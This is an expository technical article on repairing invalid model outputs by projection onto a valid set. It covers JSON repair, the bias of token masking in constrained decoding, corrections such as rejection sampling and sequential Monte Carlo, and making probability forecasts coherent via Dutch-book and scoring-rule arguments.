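# Repairing invalid model outputs, rewards and beliefs by projection onto a valid set, and the side effects

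## What it means to repair an output, a belief or a reward

A repair step takes an object that breaks a stated rule and replaces it with one that satisfies the rule. The object may be a text from a language model, a set of probabilities, a command to a motor or a record of preferences. Engineers add such steps because the next piece of software often accepts only objects that satisfy the rule, and because a small fix usually takes less computation than running the whole system again.

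A language model asked to return JSON, a plain-text format that many programs use to exchange data, might write `{"team": {"lead": "Ann", "aide": "Bob"}`. This opens two curly braces but closes only one, so a strict parser (the code that turns the text into data) rejects all of it. Such failures are ordinary. In *templar* (2026), a project in which language models draft templates for radiology reports, strict parsing rejected 115 outputs, 78 of which had broken off early and were missing between 1 and 59 closing braces.

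Beliefs can break rules too. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.7 and its opposite 0.4. These sum to 1.1 instead of 1. Anyone who acts on both numbers will pay 0.70 for a ticket worth 1 if the event happens and 0.40 for a ticket worth 1 if it doesn't, spending 1.10 for a certain return of 1. Probabilities are coherent if a single probability distribution could produce them all, so these are incoherent. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures incoherence by the profit that a bettor could guarantee against a model's forecasts, and finds a lot of it.

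A robot controller commands a torque of 1.3 from a motor whose limit is 1.0. The standard fix is clipping, which replaces any value above 1.0 with 1.0.

Finally, preferences can be circular. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked models whom a runaway car should hit. The open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete, so no ranking of the three fits all of its choices.

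### Valid sets and nearest members

The valid set is the collection of all objects that satisfy the constraint: every text that parses as JSON, every pair of probabilities that sums to 1, every torque within the limit, every set of preferences that follows a single ranking. Repair is any step that swaps an invalid object for a member of that set. Projection is the kind of repair that picks the closest member. For an object $x$, a valid set $V$ and a distance $d$, it returns

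$$\Pi(x) = \arg\min_{v \in V} d(v, x).$$

Projection does not change an object that is already valid, because its distance from itself is zero. An invalid object may have no nearest member in the valid set, or more than one. For probability distributions, *A geometric characterisation of sensitivity analysis in monomial models* (2019) gives the standard condition: a nearest member exists if the valid set includes its own boundary and every blend of any two of its members, and it is unique if the original distribution gives every outcome some probability.

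Choosing $d$ takes most of the judgment. The torque of 1.3 has one sensible nearest valid value, but the forecasts of 0.7 and 0.4 have at least two candidates. Minimizing straight-line distance subtracts 0.05 from each forecast, giving 0.65 and 0.35, while dividing both by 1.1 gives about 0.64 and 0.36. Both results are coherent, and the rule that forecasts must sum to 1 doesn't favor either.

Text is worse because several valid strings can be equally close to the broken one. The usual distance between strings is edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. Adding a brace at the end of the broken JSON makes Bob the team's aide. Adding it after "Ann" instead also produces valid JSON at the same distance, but puts the aide outside the team. Considine (2025), in *Syntax Repair as Language Intersection*, builds a repair tool around this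 problem. A parser can detect that a string is invalid but can't determine what the writer meant, so the tool finds every valid string within a set number of edits and then uses a language model to rank them by how natural they look. If the intended text is within that many edits, it will be on the list, but it may not rank first.

The circle of preferences has three equally near repairs, because reversing any one of the three choices leaves a proper ranking. In practice, people usually fit a reward model instead, a function that gives each option a score so that options with higher scores tend to win their comparisons. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes the common version, which assumes that the difference between two scores determines the probability that one option beats the other. A set of scores can't contain a circle, so fitting them removes it. If the three choices are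 equally firm, the best-fitting scores are all equal, which turns all three preferences into ties.

### Masking and renormalization

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a decoder, the code that runs the model, picks one. Masking sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero before that choice, and renormalization rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. Constrained decoding does this at every step so that the finished text always fits a grammar or a schema. According to *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026), this guarantee covers what the decoder can emit, not the probabilities the model assigns.

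Masking plus renormalization looks like a crude trick, but it is a projection in the strict sense. The relevant distance is KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p) = \sum_a r(a) \log \frac{r(a)}{p(a)}.$$

It is zero when $r$ and $p$ agree and positive otherwise. Let $p$ be the model's distribution, $A$ the set of allowed tokens and $\alpha$ the total probability that $p$ gives to $A$. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, call $\alpha$ the feasible mass. The renormalized distribution is $q(a) = p(a)/\alpha$ on the allowed tokens and zero elsewhere. Now take any other distribution $r$ that uses only allowed tokens. Since $p(a) = \alpha\, q(a)$ on $A$,

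$$\mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p) = \sum_{a \in A} r(a) \log \frac{r(a)}{\alpha\, q(a)} = \mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, q) - \log \alpha.$$

The last term doesn't depend on $r$. The term before it is never negative and is zero only at $r = q$. So $q$ is the unique closest distribution on the allowed tokens, and its distance from the original is $-\log \alpha$. This distance is zero if the model already put all its probability on allowed tokens, and it grows without limit as the feasible mass $\alpha$ approaches zero.

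The order of the arguments matters because the swapped distance, $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, r)$, is infinite for every valid $r$ whenever the model gives any probability to a forbidden token, so no valid distribution is closer than any other.

The same algebra holds if the options are whole texts and the valid set is every text that passes some check. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves this and gives a toy example with five possible outputs, whose probabilities are 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. Only the first three are valid. Their total probability is 0.5, and the closest fully valid distribution gives them 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. The best argument for this repair is that it preserves the ratios between valid outputs, so it adds no preference among them. That holds for a single choice or for whole texts filtered at once, but masking a text token by token does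 not in general give the same distribution over whole texts (*Attention Meets Reachability*, 2026).

### A refusal that becomes a confident answer

Suppose a model answering a yes/no question gives "yes" a probability of 0.06, "no" 0.02 and a refusal 0.92. The software accepts only "yes" or "no", so it masks the refusal. The total probability of the valid answers, called the feasible mass, is 0.08. Dividing each valid answer's probability by 0.08 gives "yes" 0.75 and "no" 0.25.

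By the proof above, no valid answer is closer to the original than the renormalized one, which lies at a distance of 2.53 (with natural logarithms). An even split lies at 2.67. But 2.53 is still a long way. The figure of 0.75 is correct as the probability of "yes" given that the model answers at all. A reader who sees only "yes, 75%" will probably take it for how strongly the model leaned toward "yes", which was 6%.

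The reader also cannot recover the raw distribution from the repaired one, because every raw distribution in which "yes" is three times as likely as "no" produces the same repaired distribution.

| Raw "yes" | Raw "no" | Raw refusal | Feasible mass | Repaired "yes" / "no" | KL cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 / 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.92 |
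| 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.75 / 0.25 | 2.53 |
| 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 0.9996 | 0.0004 | 0.75 / 0.25 | 7.82 |

The same loss occurs outside refusals. Torques of 1.3 and 5.0 both become 1.0, and many broken JSON strings become the same valid one. A repair maps a large set onto a smaller one, so no one can tell from the repaired output alone what the repair changed, or whether it changed anything.

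Li, He and Li (2026) read the model Qwen3.8-27B in this way in *Beyond Calibration*. They rescaled the probabilities of the "yes" and "no" tokens to sum to one and logged the total before rescaling. The median total was 0.968, so most of their readings are close to the top row of the table. But on questions that asked whether one of two labels applied, the total fell below 0.8 in 29.8% of cases, which could not be identified from the rescaled probabilities alone.

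Refusals can be far more common than that. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the option letter that scored highest as a first token with the answer the model then wrote. Llama2-7b-Chat, now an old model, refused up to 51.4% of the survey questions on public issues, and its letter and written answer disagreed up to 66.2% of the time.

The formula also fails when the feasible mass is zero, because it divides by that mass. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), which uses models to simulate survey answers, requests the 20 most likely first tokens and keeps only valid option letters. If it finds no usable probability for any option, it assigns them all the same probability. A uniform result might then mean that the model gave the options equal probability, or that it was likely to output something other than an option letter.

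### Three questions for any repair

A repair can be judged by whether a correct answer survives it, whether it changes what the system optimizes, and whether an observer can still see the failure. A repair can do well on one of these and badly on another.

A correct answer can survive the repair only if it belongs to the valid set. In the example above, masking raises the probability of "yes" from 0.06 to 0.75, which helps if "yes" is correct, but it also lowers the probability of refusing from 0.92 to zero, which hurts if the model should have refused. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that with the prompt and the preceding reasoning held fixed, masking never lowers the probability of a correct complete answer that the constraint allows. A valid answer can still be wrong. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Values, Wrong Places*, had models sort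 48 records into nested JSON. Gemma 4 12B kept 97.2% of the values but put only 53.4% in the right place, partly because it closed brackets too early. A grammar for the shape of the output stopped the early closing, but most of the affected outputs then lacked an entire top-level group of records.

Repair can interfere with learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to earn more reward. If a shield (a component that blocks or replaces unsafe actions) or a plain clipping step sits between the policy and the motor, proposed actions of 1.3 and 5.0 earn the same reward, so the learner can't tell that 1.3 was nearly valid. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this effect action aliasing. *Discrete-Time Hybrid Automata Learning* (2025), which studies a legged robot that rides a skateboard, describes how a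 mismatch between the clipped action and the learning update can even push a policy further beyond the limit. In *Only Project Once*, Aebersold, Massoudi and Fuge (2026) observe a similar problem in neural networks that propose engineering designs. If training penalizes only the violations left after repair, and repair removes nearly all of them, the network has almost no incentive to produce valid designs by itself.

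The same worry applies to reward models, because a model trained on the fitted score learns from a single ranking that leaves out any cycles in the original preferences. This loss matters if the cycles are more than noise. Chawla and colleagues tested this on seven models and found that in nearly all cases, a single ranking with random error could not explain the cycles.

An observer can see the failure only if the raw output, the feasible mass, or at least a count of repairs is kept alongside the repaired output. Keeping one of these is not hard. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), a study of how language models reason about opponents in a game, reports 24 repaired actions among 5,000 decisions in one set of runs. It also includes a game in which a random move replaced an incomplete response, and states that the score measures the deployed system, not just the model's correctly parsed moves.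 *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) excludes invalid and refused answers from its accuracy figures and publishes their rate separately. It also gives the result with each one counted as a miss, so a reader can see how much excluding them matters.

Proofs, experiments and field observation answer different parts of these questions. A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, including untested ones, but it can't establish that a given product meets them. For example, the theorem by Nguyen and colleagues assumes a fixed prompt, but a developer who switches to JSON usually rewrites the prompt too. An experiment can keep the prompt fixed and turn only the mask on and off, which isolates the mask's effect, but only for the models and tasks tested. Field observation shows which repairs engineers install and, if someone counted, how often they are triggered. *GutenOCR* (2026), for instance,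 passes the outputs of its document-reading models through a JSON repair library before scoring them. This is good evidence of normal practice, but it doesn't show what the scores would have been without the library.

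## Proofs about masking invalid tokens

Masking and renormalizing a single choice gives the closest valid distribution. But a text takes many such choices, and repairing each one in turn usually gives a different distribution from repairing the text as a whole. Several papers from 2026 work out the difference. Their results and the theorem of Nguyen and colleagues about valid correct answers all depend on one short formula.

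### How constrained decoding runs

Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, use a small grammar for expressions such as `(bvand s t)`, which applies an operator to two inputs. The operator can be `bvand`, `bvor` or `bvlshr`. Suppose the decoder has written `(bv` so far. It then does the following:

1. It tracks the grammar state. A parser records the completed units, here only the opening parenthesis, and a lexer records the unfinished unit `bv`.
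2. It finds the allowed next tokens. A token qualifies if at least one valid text begins with everything written so far plus that token. Here `a`, `l` and `o` qualify and `x` doesn't.
3. It masks the rest.
4. It renormalizes, dividing the remaining probabilities by the feasible mass.
5. It samples a token, appends it and updates the state.

The decoder may write the end-of-text marker only when the text so far is valid. *Attention Meets Reachability* proves that every finished text is therefore valid. It also proves that two grammars describing the same set of texts produce the same mask, so rewriting a grammar can change the decoder's speed but not the probabilities of what it writes.

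The guarantee doesn't cover texts that never end. A decoder writing JSON can keep opening braces, each one legal, until it reaches its length limit. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, tested masking on function calls in JSON with a limit of 128 tokens. Even when they ran four copies of the decoder side by side and kept the promising ones, only 95.26% of the outputs were valid. They raised this to 100%, with almost no extra time, by also masking any token after which the text could no longer end validly within the limit.

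### The masked distribution and the ideal one

Write $p(y)$ for the probability that the unmasked model writes the whole text $y$, and $Z$ for the total probability of all valid texts. The ideal distribution drops the invalid texts and rescales the valid ones once:

$$p^*(y) = \frac{p(y)}{Z}.$$

This is what the model would write, given that the result happens to be valid.

A three-bit example from Dang and colleagues shows that masking doesn't give the ideal distribution. The model writes three bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the rule requires exactly one 1. The valid texts are 001, 010 and 100. Each has a raw probability of 1/8, so the ideal distribution gives each 1/3.

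When the decoder masks one bit at a time, it picks 0 or 1 for the first bit with probability 1/2 each, since both can still lead to a valid text. After a 0, the second bit is also 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each, and it determines the third. After a 1, the other two bits must be 0. So 001 and 010 each have probability 1/4, and 100 has probability 1/2.

| Text | Raw | Feasible mass at each step | Product | Masked | Ideal |
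|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 1/8 | 1, 1, 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 010 | 1/8 | 1, 1, 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 100 | 1/8 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The model assigns equal probability to the three texts, but the masked decoder produces 100 twice as often as either of the others. This difference comes entirely from the order in which the rule excludes options.

### Dividing by the feasible masses

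The table suggests the general rule. Let $\alpha_t(y)$ be the feasible mass at step $t$ on the way to a valid text $y$ of $T$ tokens. Masking divides the probability of each token by the feasible mass at that step. Multiplying over all the steps gives the probability of the whole text:

$$q(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\alpha_t(y)} = \frac{p(y)}{\prod_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t(y)}.$$

The ideal distribution divides the probability of every valid text by the same number, $Z$, while masking divides each text's probability by that text's own product. A text gets too much probability if its product is smaller than $Z$ and too little if its product is larger. In the example $Z$ is 3/8, so 100 gets too much probability (its product is 1/4) and the other two texts get too little (their products are 1/2).

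Reddy and colleagues use this formula to argue that feasible mass is a source of bias, because dividing by it can steer the decoder toward beginnings that are easy to keep valid instead of toward correct answers. They also show that the KL divergence of the masked distribution from the raw model is the sum of the individual steps' divergences, $-\log \alpha_t$, averaged over masked texts. For the three bits this comes to 1.04, while the ideal distribution's divergence is 0.98, so projecting at each step doesn't produce the valid distribution nearest to the raw model.

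However, a low feasible mass biases the choice between valid texts only if the product of feasible masses differs from one text to another. Reddy and colleagues describe a toy task in which the output is a fixed JSON opening followed by a single answer token. A model that was about to write "The answer is" gives the opening brace very little probability, so the KL divergence is large. But every valid output starts with the same forced tokens, so the product is the same for all of them, and masking gives exactly the ideal distribution.

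The answers can still get worse in that task because the model has to predict them after an opening it would rarely have written, and its predictions there may be poor. The ideal distribution starts from the same opening, so a method that samples from it perfectly would have the same problem.

### The chance of finishing validly

At the first of the three bits, masking treats 0 and 1 alike because both are legal. They aren't equally promising. If the model continues freely after a 0, it produces a valid text half the time, and after a 1 only a quarter of the time. Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, call this chance future validity. Write it as $h$. By Bayes' rule, the ideal probability of a next token $v$ is

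$$p^*(v \mid y_{<t}) = p(v \mid y_{<t}) \cdot \frac{h(y_{<t}\,v)}{h(y_{<t})}.$$

For the first bit, this gives a probability of (1/2 × 1/2) / (3/8) = 2/3 for a 0 and 1/3 for a 1. Plain masking amounts to setting $h$ to 1 for every allowed token, however unlikely a valid ending is after it.

In the example, the whole error enters at the first bit, where the feasible mass is 1 and the mask removes nothing, so monitoring the feasible mass would give no warning there. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) gives a more natural case, in which no word may have more than five letters. A decoder that has written "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" has broken no rule, but it must now end the word. The feasible mass drops sharply at that point, and the decoder can't go back and write "loan".

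A system that masks invalid tokens can correct for the bias later if it logs the feasible masses. Since $q(y)\prod_t \alpha_t(y) = p(y)$, the product of the masses for a finished text is the weight that undoes the bias. The average of this product over masked texts is $Z$, the probability that the model would write a valid text without masking. For the three bits, this is 1/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 3/8. The system can therefore estimate $Z$ even though it never emits an invalid text.

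### When masking is exact and how far off it can be

*Attention Meets Reachability* and Nie et al. both prove that, at a given point in a text, masking gives the ideal next-token probabilities if and only if $h$ is the same for every allowed token. This condition roughly holds for permissive rules, which the model would probably satisfy whichever token came next. It fails badly for nested structures, where one more opening bracket can make a valid ending much less likely.

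*Attention Meets Reachability* also bounds the error. If the largest $h$ among the allowed tokens is $\Gamma$ times the smallest, the KL divergence of the masked choice from the ideal one is at most $\log \Gamma$. In the paper's example, the only valid texts are "a" and "ba". The model begins with "a" 60% of the time and "b" 40% of the time, and it finishes validly after "a" with probability 0.1 and after "b" with probability 0.01. Masking produces "ba" 40% of the time, but the ideal is 6.25%. Here $\Gamma$ is 10, so the bound is 2.30, while the actual divergence is about 0.47. The bound is loose, and it is not very informative if some allowed token has almost no chance of leading to a valid text.

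Nie and colleagues measured the gap between the masked and ideal distributions by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event and runs from 0 to 1. They had the model Qwen3-8B write strings of balanced brackets, at most 16 characters long and nested at most three deep. The distance was 0.996, so the two distributions barely overlapped. Without masking, the model would have written a valid string about once in ten million tries. For JSON languages with 3 to 24 valid strings, the distance ranged from 0.17 to 0.68.

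The error can also consistently go in one direction. With a toy language model on the same bracket task, masked strings averaged 5.85 characters, against 2.77 under the ideal distribution, and were more deeply nested. Nie and colleagues could compute the ideal distribution because all of these languages are small enough to list every valid string. The results show that the bias can be very large, but they're a poor guide to its size in an ordinary schema with free-text fields.

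Speculative decoding doesn't remove the bias from masking. This common method speeds up generation by having a small model draft several tokens, which the large model checks with a test that exactly preserves the large model's distribution. Nie and colleagues prove that applying the mask first makes the test preserve the masked distribution instead. Across 33 combinations of models and grammars, the sampled outputs matched the masked distribution to within 0.007.

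Multiplying by $h$ would fix this, but Nie and colleagues prove that computing $h$ is #P-hard for general context-free grammars, which describe most nested formats. Their proof uses a model that picks every symbol uniformly at random. For this model, $h$ is the number of valid continuations divided by the number of possible ones, so computing it means counting valid strings, which is as hard as any problem of counting solutions.

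An estimate of $h$ can be enough. If its error is at most $\delta$ for every allowed token, the total variation distance from the ideal choice is at most $\delta / (\bar h - \delta)$, where $\bar h$ is the average of $h$ over masked choices and must be larger than $\delta$. At the first of the three bits, $\bar h$ is 3/8, so an error of 0.01 moves the distribution by less than 0.03. If $\bar h$ is one in ten million, the error must be smaller than that for the bound to apply, so the guarantee is weakest where masking does the most damage.

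### Why masking can't hurt a valid correct answer

The theorem of Nguyen and colleagues follows from the same formula in one line. Fix the prompt and any reasoning that the model has already written, and let $y^*$ be the correct answer as an exact sequence of tokens. If $y^*$ is valid, masking gives it the probability

$$q(y^*) = \frac{p(y^*)}{\prod_t \alpha_t(y^*)} \;\ge\; p(y^*),$$

because every feasible mass is at most 1. The probability strictly rises if, anywhere along the path of $y^*$, the mask removes a token that had some probability. The proof concerns sampling, but a similar argument covers a decoder that always takes the most likely token. If that token is correct and allowed, it's still the most likely one after the mask has removed others.

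This is consistent with the results on bias, because the theorem compares masking with the raw model, while the bias is measured against the ideal distribution. Masking can raise an answer's probability above its raw value and still leave it below its ideal value. Özgü and colleagues give a five-bit example that shows this more starkly than the three-bit one. The valid texts are 00000 and all 16 texts that begin with 1, and the model again picks every bit at random.

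| If the correct answer is | Raw | Masked | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 001 (three bits) | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.333 |
| 100 (three bits) | 0.125 | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| 10000 (five bits) | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.059 |
| 00000 (five bits) | 0.031 | 0.500 | 0.059 |

Masking can also raise an answer's probability too much, which helps if that answer is correct. But suppose that 10000 is correct. Its probability stays at 1/32, because the mask removes nothing along its path, so accuracy doesn't fall, as the theorem guarantees. But the probability of the wrong answer 00000 rises from 1/32 to 1/2. The raw model would have written an invalid text 15 times in 32, and a parser would have caught those failures. The masked decoder writes only valid texts, so a parser can't catch any of its wrong answers.

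The theorem counts an invalid output as a wrong answer. That is reasonable for a benchmark that allows one attempt, but if a system can try again or pass the case to a person, an invalid output is more useful than a valid wrong one. In the five-bit example, retrying after every rejection would have produced the correct answer 1 time in 17, nearly twice as often as masking.

The theorem also assumes that the correct answer is in the valid set, because masking gives any excluded answer zero probability. Nguyen and colleagues say that engineers can usually ensure this by constraining only the format and letting the answer field hold any string. Their tighter constraints use knowledge of the task. Allowing only integers from 0 to 999 is safe for a mathematics contest whose answers are always in that range, but on general algebra problems it would make −3 and 2.5 impossible to write.

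A mask can also exclude a correct answer because of its format alone. Models often wrap JSON in a Markdown code fence, the marks that set off a block of code, and a schema for bare JSON forbids the fence. Nguyen and colleagues count fenced answers as failures, so their theorem still holds. But if a developer's software strips the fences before parsing, the mask forbids correct answers, and the theorem doesn't apply to that developer.

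The proof also holds the reasoning fixed. If the mask covers the reasoning as well, it may remove good lines of thought along with bad ones. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that accuracy could then rise or fall, and that only experiments can settle which.

### Corrections and what they cost

Rejection sampling is the simplest correction. It lets the model write a whole text without a mask, throws the text away if it's invalid and tries again. The results follow the ideal distribution exactly, and an observer can count the discarded texts to see how often the model failed. It takes $1/Z$ attempts on average, which is fewer than three for the three bits but about ten million for the bracket task with Qwen3-8B.

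Lipkin and colleagues apply the idea to single tokens. Their decoder draws a token, checks it and draws again if the rule forbids it, so it doesn't have to check every token in a vocabulary of more than 100,000. This samples from the same distribution as masking, so it doesn't remove the bias by itself. But if the decoder runs the loop twice and counts $n$ rejections in total, $1/(n+1)$ is an unbiased estimate of the feasible mass. A faster version never redraws a rejected token and adjusts the estimate accordingly.

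Sequential Monte Carlo uses these estimates. It runs several copies of the decoder, multiplies each copy's weight by its feasible mass after every token, and occasionally duplicates copies with high weights and drops those with low weights. A copy that has just written "mortg" gets a tiny weight and is soon dropped. The outputs approach the ideal distribution as the number of copies grows.

In 2024, Park and colleagues introduced grammar-aligned decoding, which estimates future validity from the invalid beginnings it finds while sampling. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) explains that their algorithm, ASAp, starts with an estimate of $h$ that is too high and subtracts the probability of each invalid beginning it finds. In the three-bit example, ASAp starts out as plain masking. If it first draws 100, it finds that no valid text begins with 11 or 101 and lowers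 its estimate for a leading 1 from 1 to 1/4. Its estimate for a leading 0 is still 1, so the next draw starts with a 1 with probability 1/5, when the correct probability is 1/3. Once it has drawn all three valid texts, its estimates are exact.

Real grammars have far more dead ends. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that ASAp must find each error before subtracting it, so with many errors it becomes about as slow as rejection sampling. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) keeps the record of dead ends but draws each sample by rejection, which makes even the first sample exact. In a small trial by Özgü and colleagues, this method still rejected 44% to 62% of its attempts.

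Nie and colleagues compared several ways of estimating $h$ on the bracket task with the toy model. One-step lookahead approximates $h$ by the feasible mass at the following token. The trial-continuation method generates continuations from each candidate token with the model and counts how often they end validly.

| Estimate of future validity | Distance from ideal | Extra model runs per token |
|---|---|---|
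| None (plain masking) | 0.418 | 0 |
| One-step lookahead, reusing current probabilities | 0.359 | 0 |
| One-step lookahead, fresh probabilities | 0.290 | 1.4 |
| Four trial continuations | 0.047 | 43.2 |
| Eight trial continuations | 0.018 | 86.4 |
| Exact calculation in advance | 0.014 | 0 |

The exact calculation works only for languages small enough to enumerate, and its remaining distance of 0.014 is sampling noise. The low-compute lookahead can increase the distance, as it did on three small JSON schemas, in one case from 0.575 to 0.622, because a single token in these schemas can change everything that may follow.

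Dang and colleagues look ahead with a hidden Markov model, a simpler model that generates text by moving among a fixed number of hidden states. They train it to imitate the language model, and they can calculate exactly its chance of reaching a valid ending. They use the result to adjust the language model's next-token probabilities, then run sequential Monte Carlo to correct the remaining error. Training takes a few GPU hours. Generation takes 3.1 to 10.2 times as long per token as with no constraint, compared with 1.08 times for plain masking.

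The gains in accuracy are modest. With 16 copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the method got 71.6% of JSON function calls right, against 69.7% with plain masking. On SQL database queries, it scored 69.1% against 67.2% with eight copies, but with a single copy it did worse than masking, at 56.2% against 59.8%. Moving closer to the ideal distribution makes the output match the model's own probabilities more closely, which improves accuracy only as far as those probabilities favor correct answers.

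Özgü and colleagues try to get most of the correction with almost no extra computation during decoding. They sample 1,000 texts per grammar without the mask and label every token by whether its finished text was valid. They then fit a small model that predicts this label from the parser state, the lexer state and the candidate token. During decoding, they multiply each allowed token's probability by the predicted chance that the finished text will be valid, then renormalize. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the language model with the mask in place.

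On 14 grammars for bit-vector expressions, the logistic regression version of this correction cut the average KL divergence from the ideal distribution, from 0.16 to 0.04. It beat plain masking on 12 of the 14. It was also slightly faster, taking 2.52 seconds per text instead of 2.97, probably because it avoided some of the long endings that masking forces. ASAp had an average divergence of 0.35 and took 16.62 seconds per text, although Özgü and colleagues stopped it at 100 samples per grammar, before its estimates had settled. On a full SQL grammar, ASAp needed about 84 minutes for one sample.

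The SQL results give weaker support for the new correction. It improved on masking for three of four queries but did worse on the one that joined two tables (0.375 against 0.251). The comparison may also miss part of the bias, because it covers only valid texts that the model wrote in 1,000 unmasked draws. If masking leads the decoder to a valid text that the raw model would almost never write, the calculation probably omits that text.

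## Proofs about making probabilities consistent

Masking repairs a single distribution over tokens, but a forecaster who answers several related questions gives a separate probability for each. Together these numbers can break the rules of probability even if each one looks reasonable. With the right choice of distance, projection improves the forecaster's total score whatever the outcomes, which is a stronger guarantee than it has for text.

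### Sure profits and the set of coherent forecasts

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that the mathematician Bruno de Finetti identified degrees of belief with betting quotients, the prices at which a person would buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if an event happens. He proved that forecasts for a finite list of events are coherent if and only if no bettor can make a sure profit by trading with the forecasts as prices.

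Andrews and Sarkar give an example from a language model asked about a stock's next daily return, measured in standard deviations. It gave a probability of 0.4000 that the return would be between −1 and 0, 0.3833 for between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 for between −1 and 1. The first two events exclude each other and the third is their union, so the first two probabilities should add to the third, but their sum is 0.0334 too low. A bettor can buy a third of a ticket on each narrower range and sell a third of a ticket on the wider one. The payouts cancel in every outcome, and the bettor keeps 0.0334/3, or about 0.0111.

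The theorem has a geometric form. If we write 1 for each event that happens and 0 for each that doesn't, the three possible outcomes are the points (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0). A coherent forecast is an average of these points, weighted by the probability of each outcome, so the coherent forecasts form a triangle with the outcomes as its corners. For any finite list of events, the coherent forecasts are all the weighted averages of the possible outcomes, a set called their convex hull. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) gives a short proof of this.

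De Finetti's theorem follows from the picture. If a forecast is inside the hull, its weights are probabilities under which every bet has an expected profit of zero, so no combination of bets can win in every outcome. If a forecast $p$ is outside, a flat surface separates it from the hull. Let $b$ be the direction perpendicular to that surface, pointing toward the hull. Then for every possible outcome $v$,

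$$b \cdot (v - p) > 0.$$

The left side is the profit from buying $b_i$ tickets on each event $i$ at the price $p_i$ (selling them if $b_i$ is negative). In the stock example, $b$ is (1/3, 1/3, −1/3).

### Distances that match a score

A scoring rule sets the penalty for a forecast once the outcome is known. A rule is proper if forecasters expect the lowest penalty when they report what they believe. Squared error is proper. In an example from Predd and colleagues, someone who believes 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 for reporting 0.6 and 0.2425 for reporting 0.65. Absolute error is not proper, because reporting 0.65 instead of 0.6 lowers the expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47.

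Every proper scoring rule has a matching distance, called a Bregman divergence. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, describe it as the extra penalty to expect for reporting $x$ when the true probability is $y$. In general, it takes a strictly convex function $\Phi$ and measures the gap at $y$ between the function and its tangent at $x$:

$$d(y, x) = \Phi(y) - \Phi(x) - \nabla\Phi(x) \cdot (y - x).$$

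If $\Phi$ is the sum of squares, $d$ is squared distance, which matches squared error. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty is $-\log$ of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. This rule matches binary KL divergence, which is the KL divergence over each event and its complement, summed over the events.

Let $\hat{x}$ be the projection of $x$ onto a valid set that is convex and includes its own boundary. Then every $y$ in that set satisfies

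$$d(y, \hat{x}) \le d(y, x) - d(\hat{x}, x).$$

For squared distance, this is a version of the Pythagorean theorem. The lines from $\hat{x}$ to $x$ and from $\hat{x}$ to $y$ meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees, so the squared distance from $x$ to $y$ is at least the sum of the squared distances from $\hat{x}$ to $x$ and from $\hat{x}$ to $y$.

The possible outcomes are corners of the coherent set, so $y$ can be any of them. The divergence from an outcome to a forecast is the forecast's penalty, up to a constant. This gives the dominance theorem of Predd and colleagues: for any continuous proper scoring rule, the matching projection of an incoherent forecast gets a lower total penalty in every possible outcome. Hess and Levine state that the penalty falls by at least $d(\hat{x}, x)$, the distance that the repair moved the forecast. No other forecast does at least as well as a coherent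 one in every outcome, because anyone who believes the coherent forecast expects a lower penalty from reporting it than from reporting any other.

Predd and colleagues consider a forecaster who gives event E a probability of 0.95 and event F only 0.55, although F happens whenever E does. The nearest coherent forecast under squared distance is 0.75 for both. The repair moves the forecast by a squared distance of 0.08, so the penalty must fall by at least that much.

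| What happens | Stated (0.95, 0.55) | Nearest coherent (0.75, 0.75) | Another coherent forecast (0.60, 0.90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E and F | 0.205 | 0.125 | 0.170 |
| F only | 1.105 | 0.625 | 0.370 |
| Neither | 1.205 | 1.125 | 1.170 |

The penalty falls by exactly 0.08 in two cases and by 0.48 in the other. The forecast in the last column also has a lower penalty than the stated forecast in every row, so the nearest coherent forecast isn't the only one guaranteed to be an improvement. Which of the two coherent forecasts is better depends on the outcome.

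### The three stock forecasts, repaired

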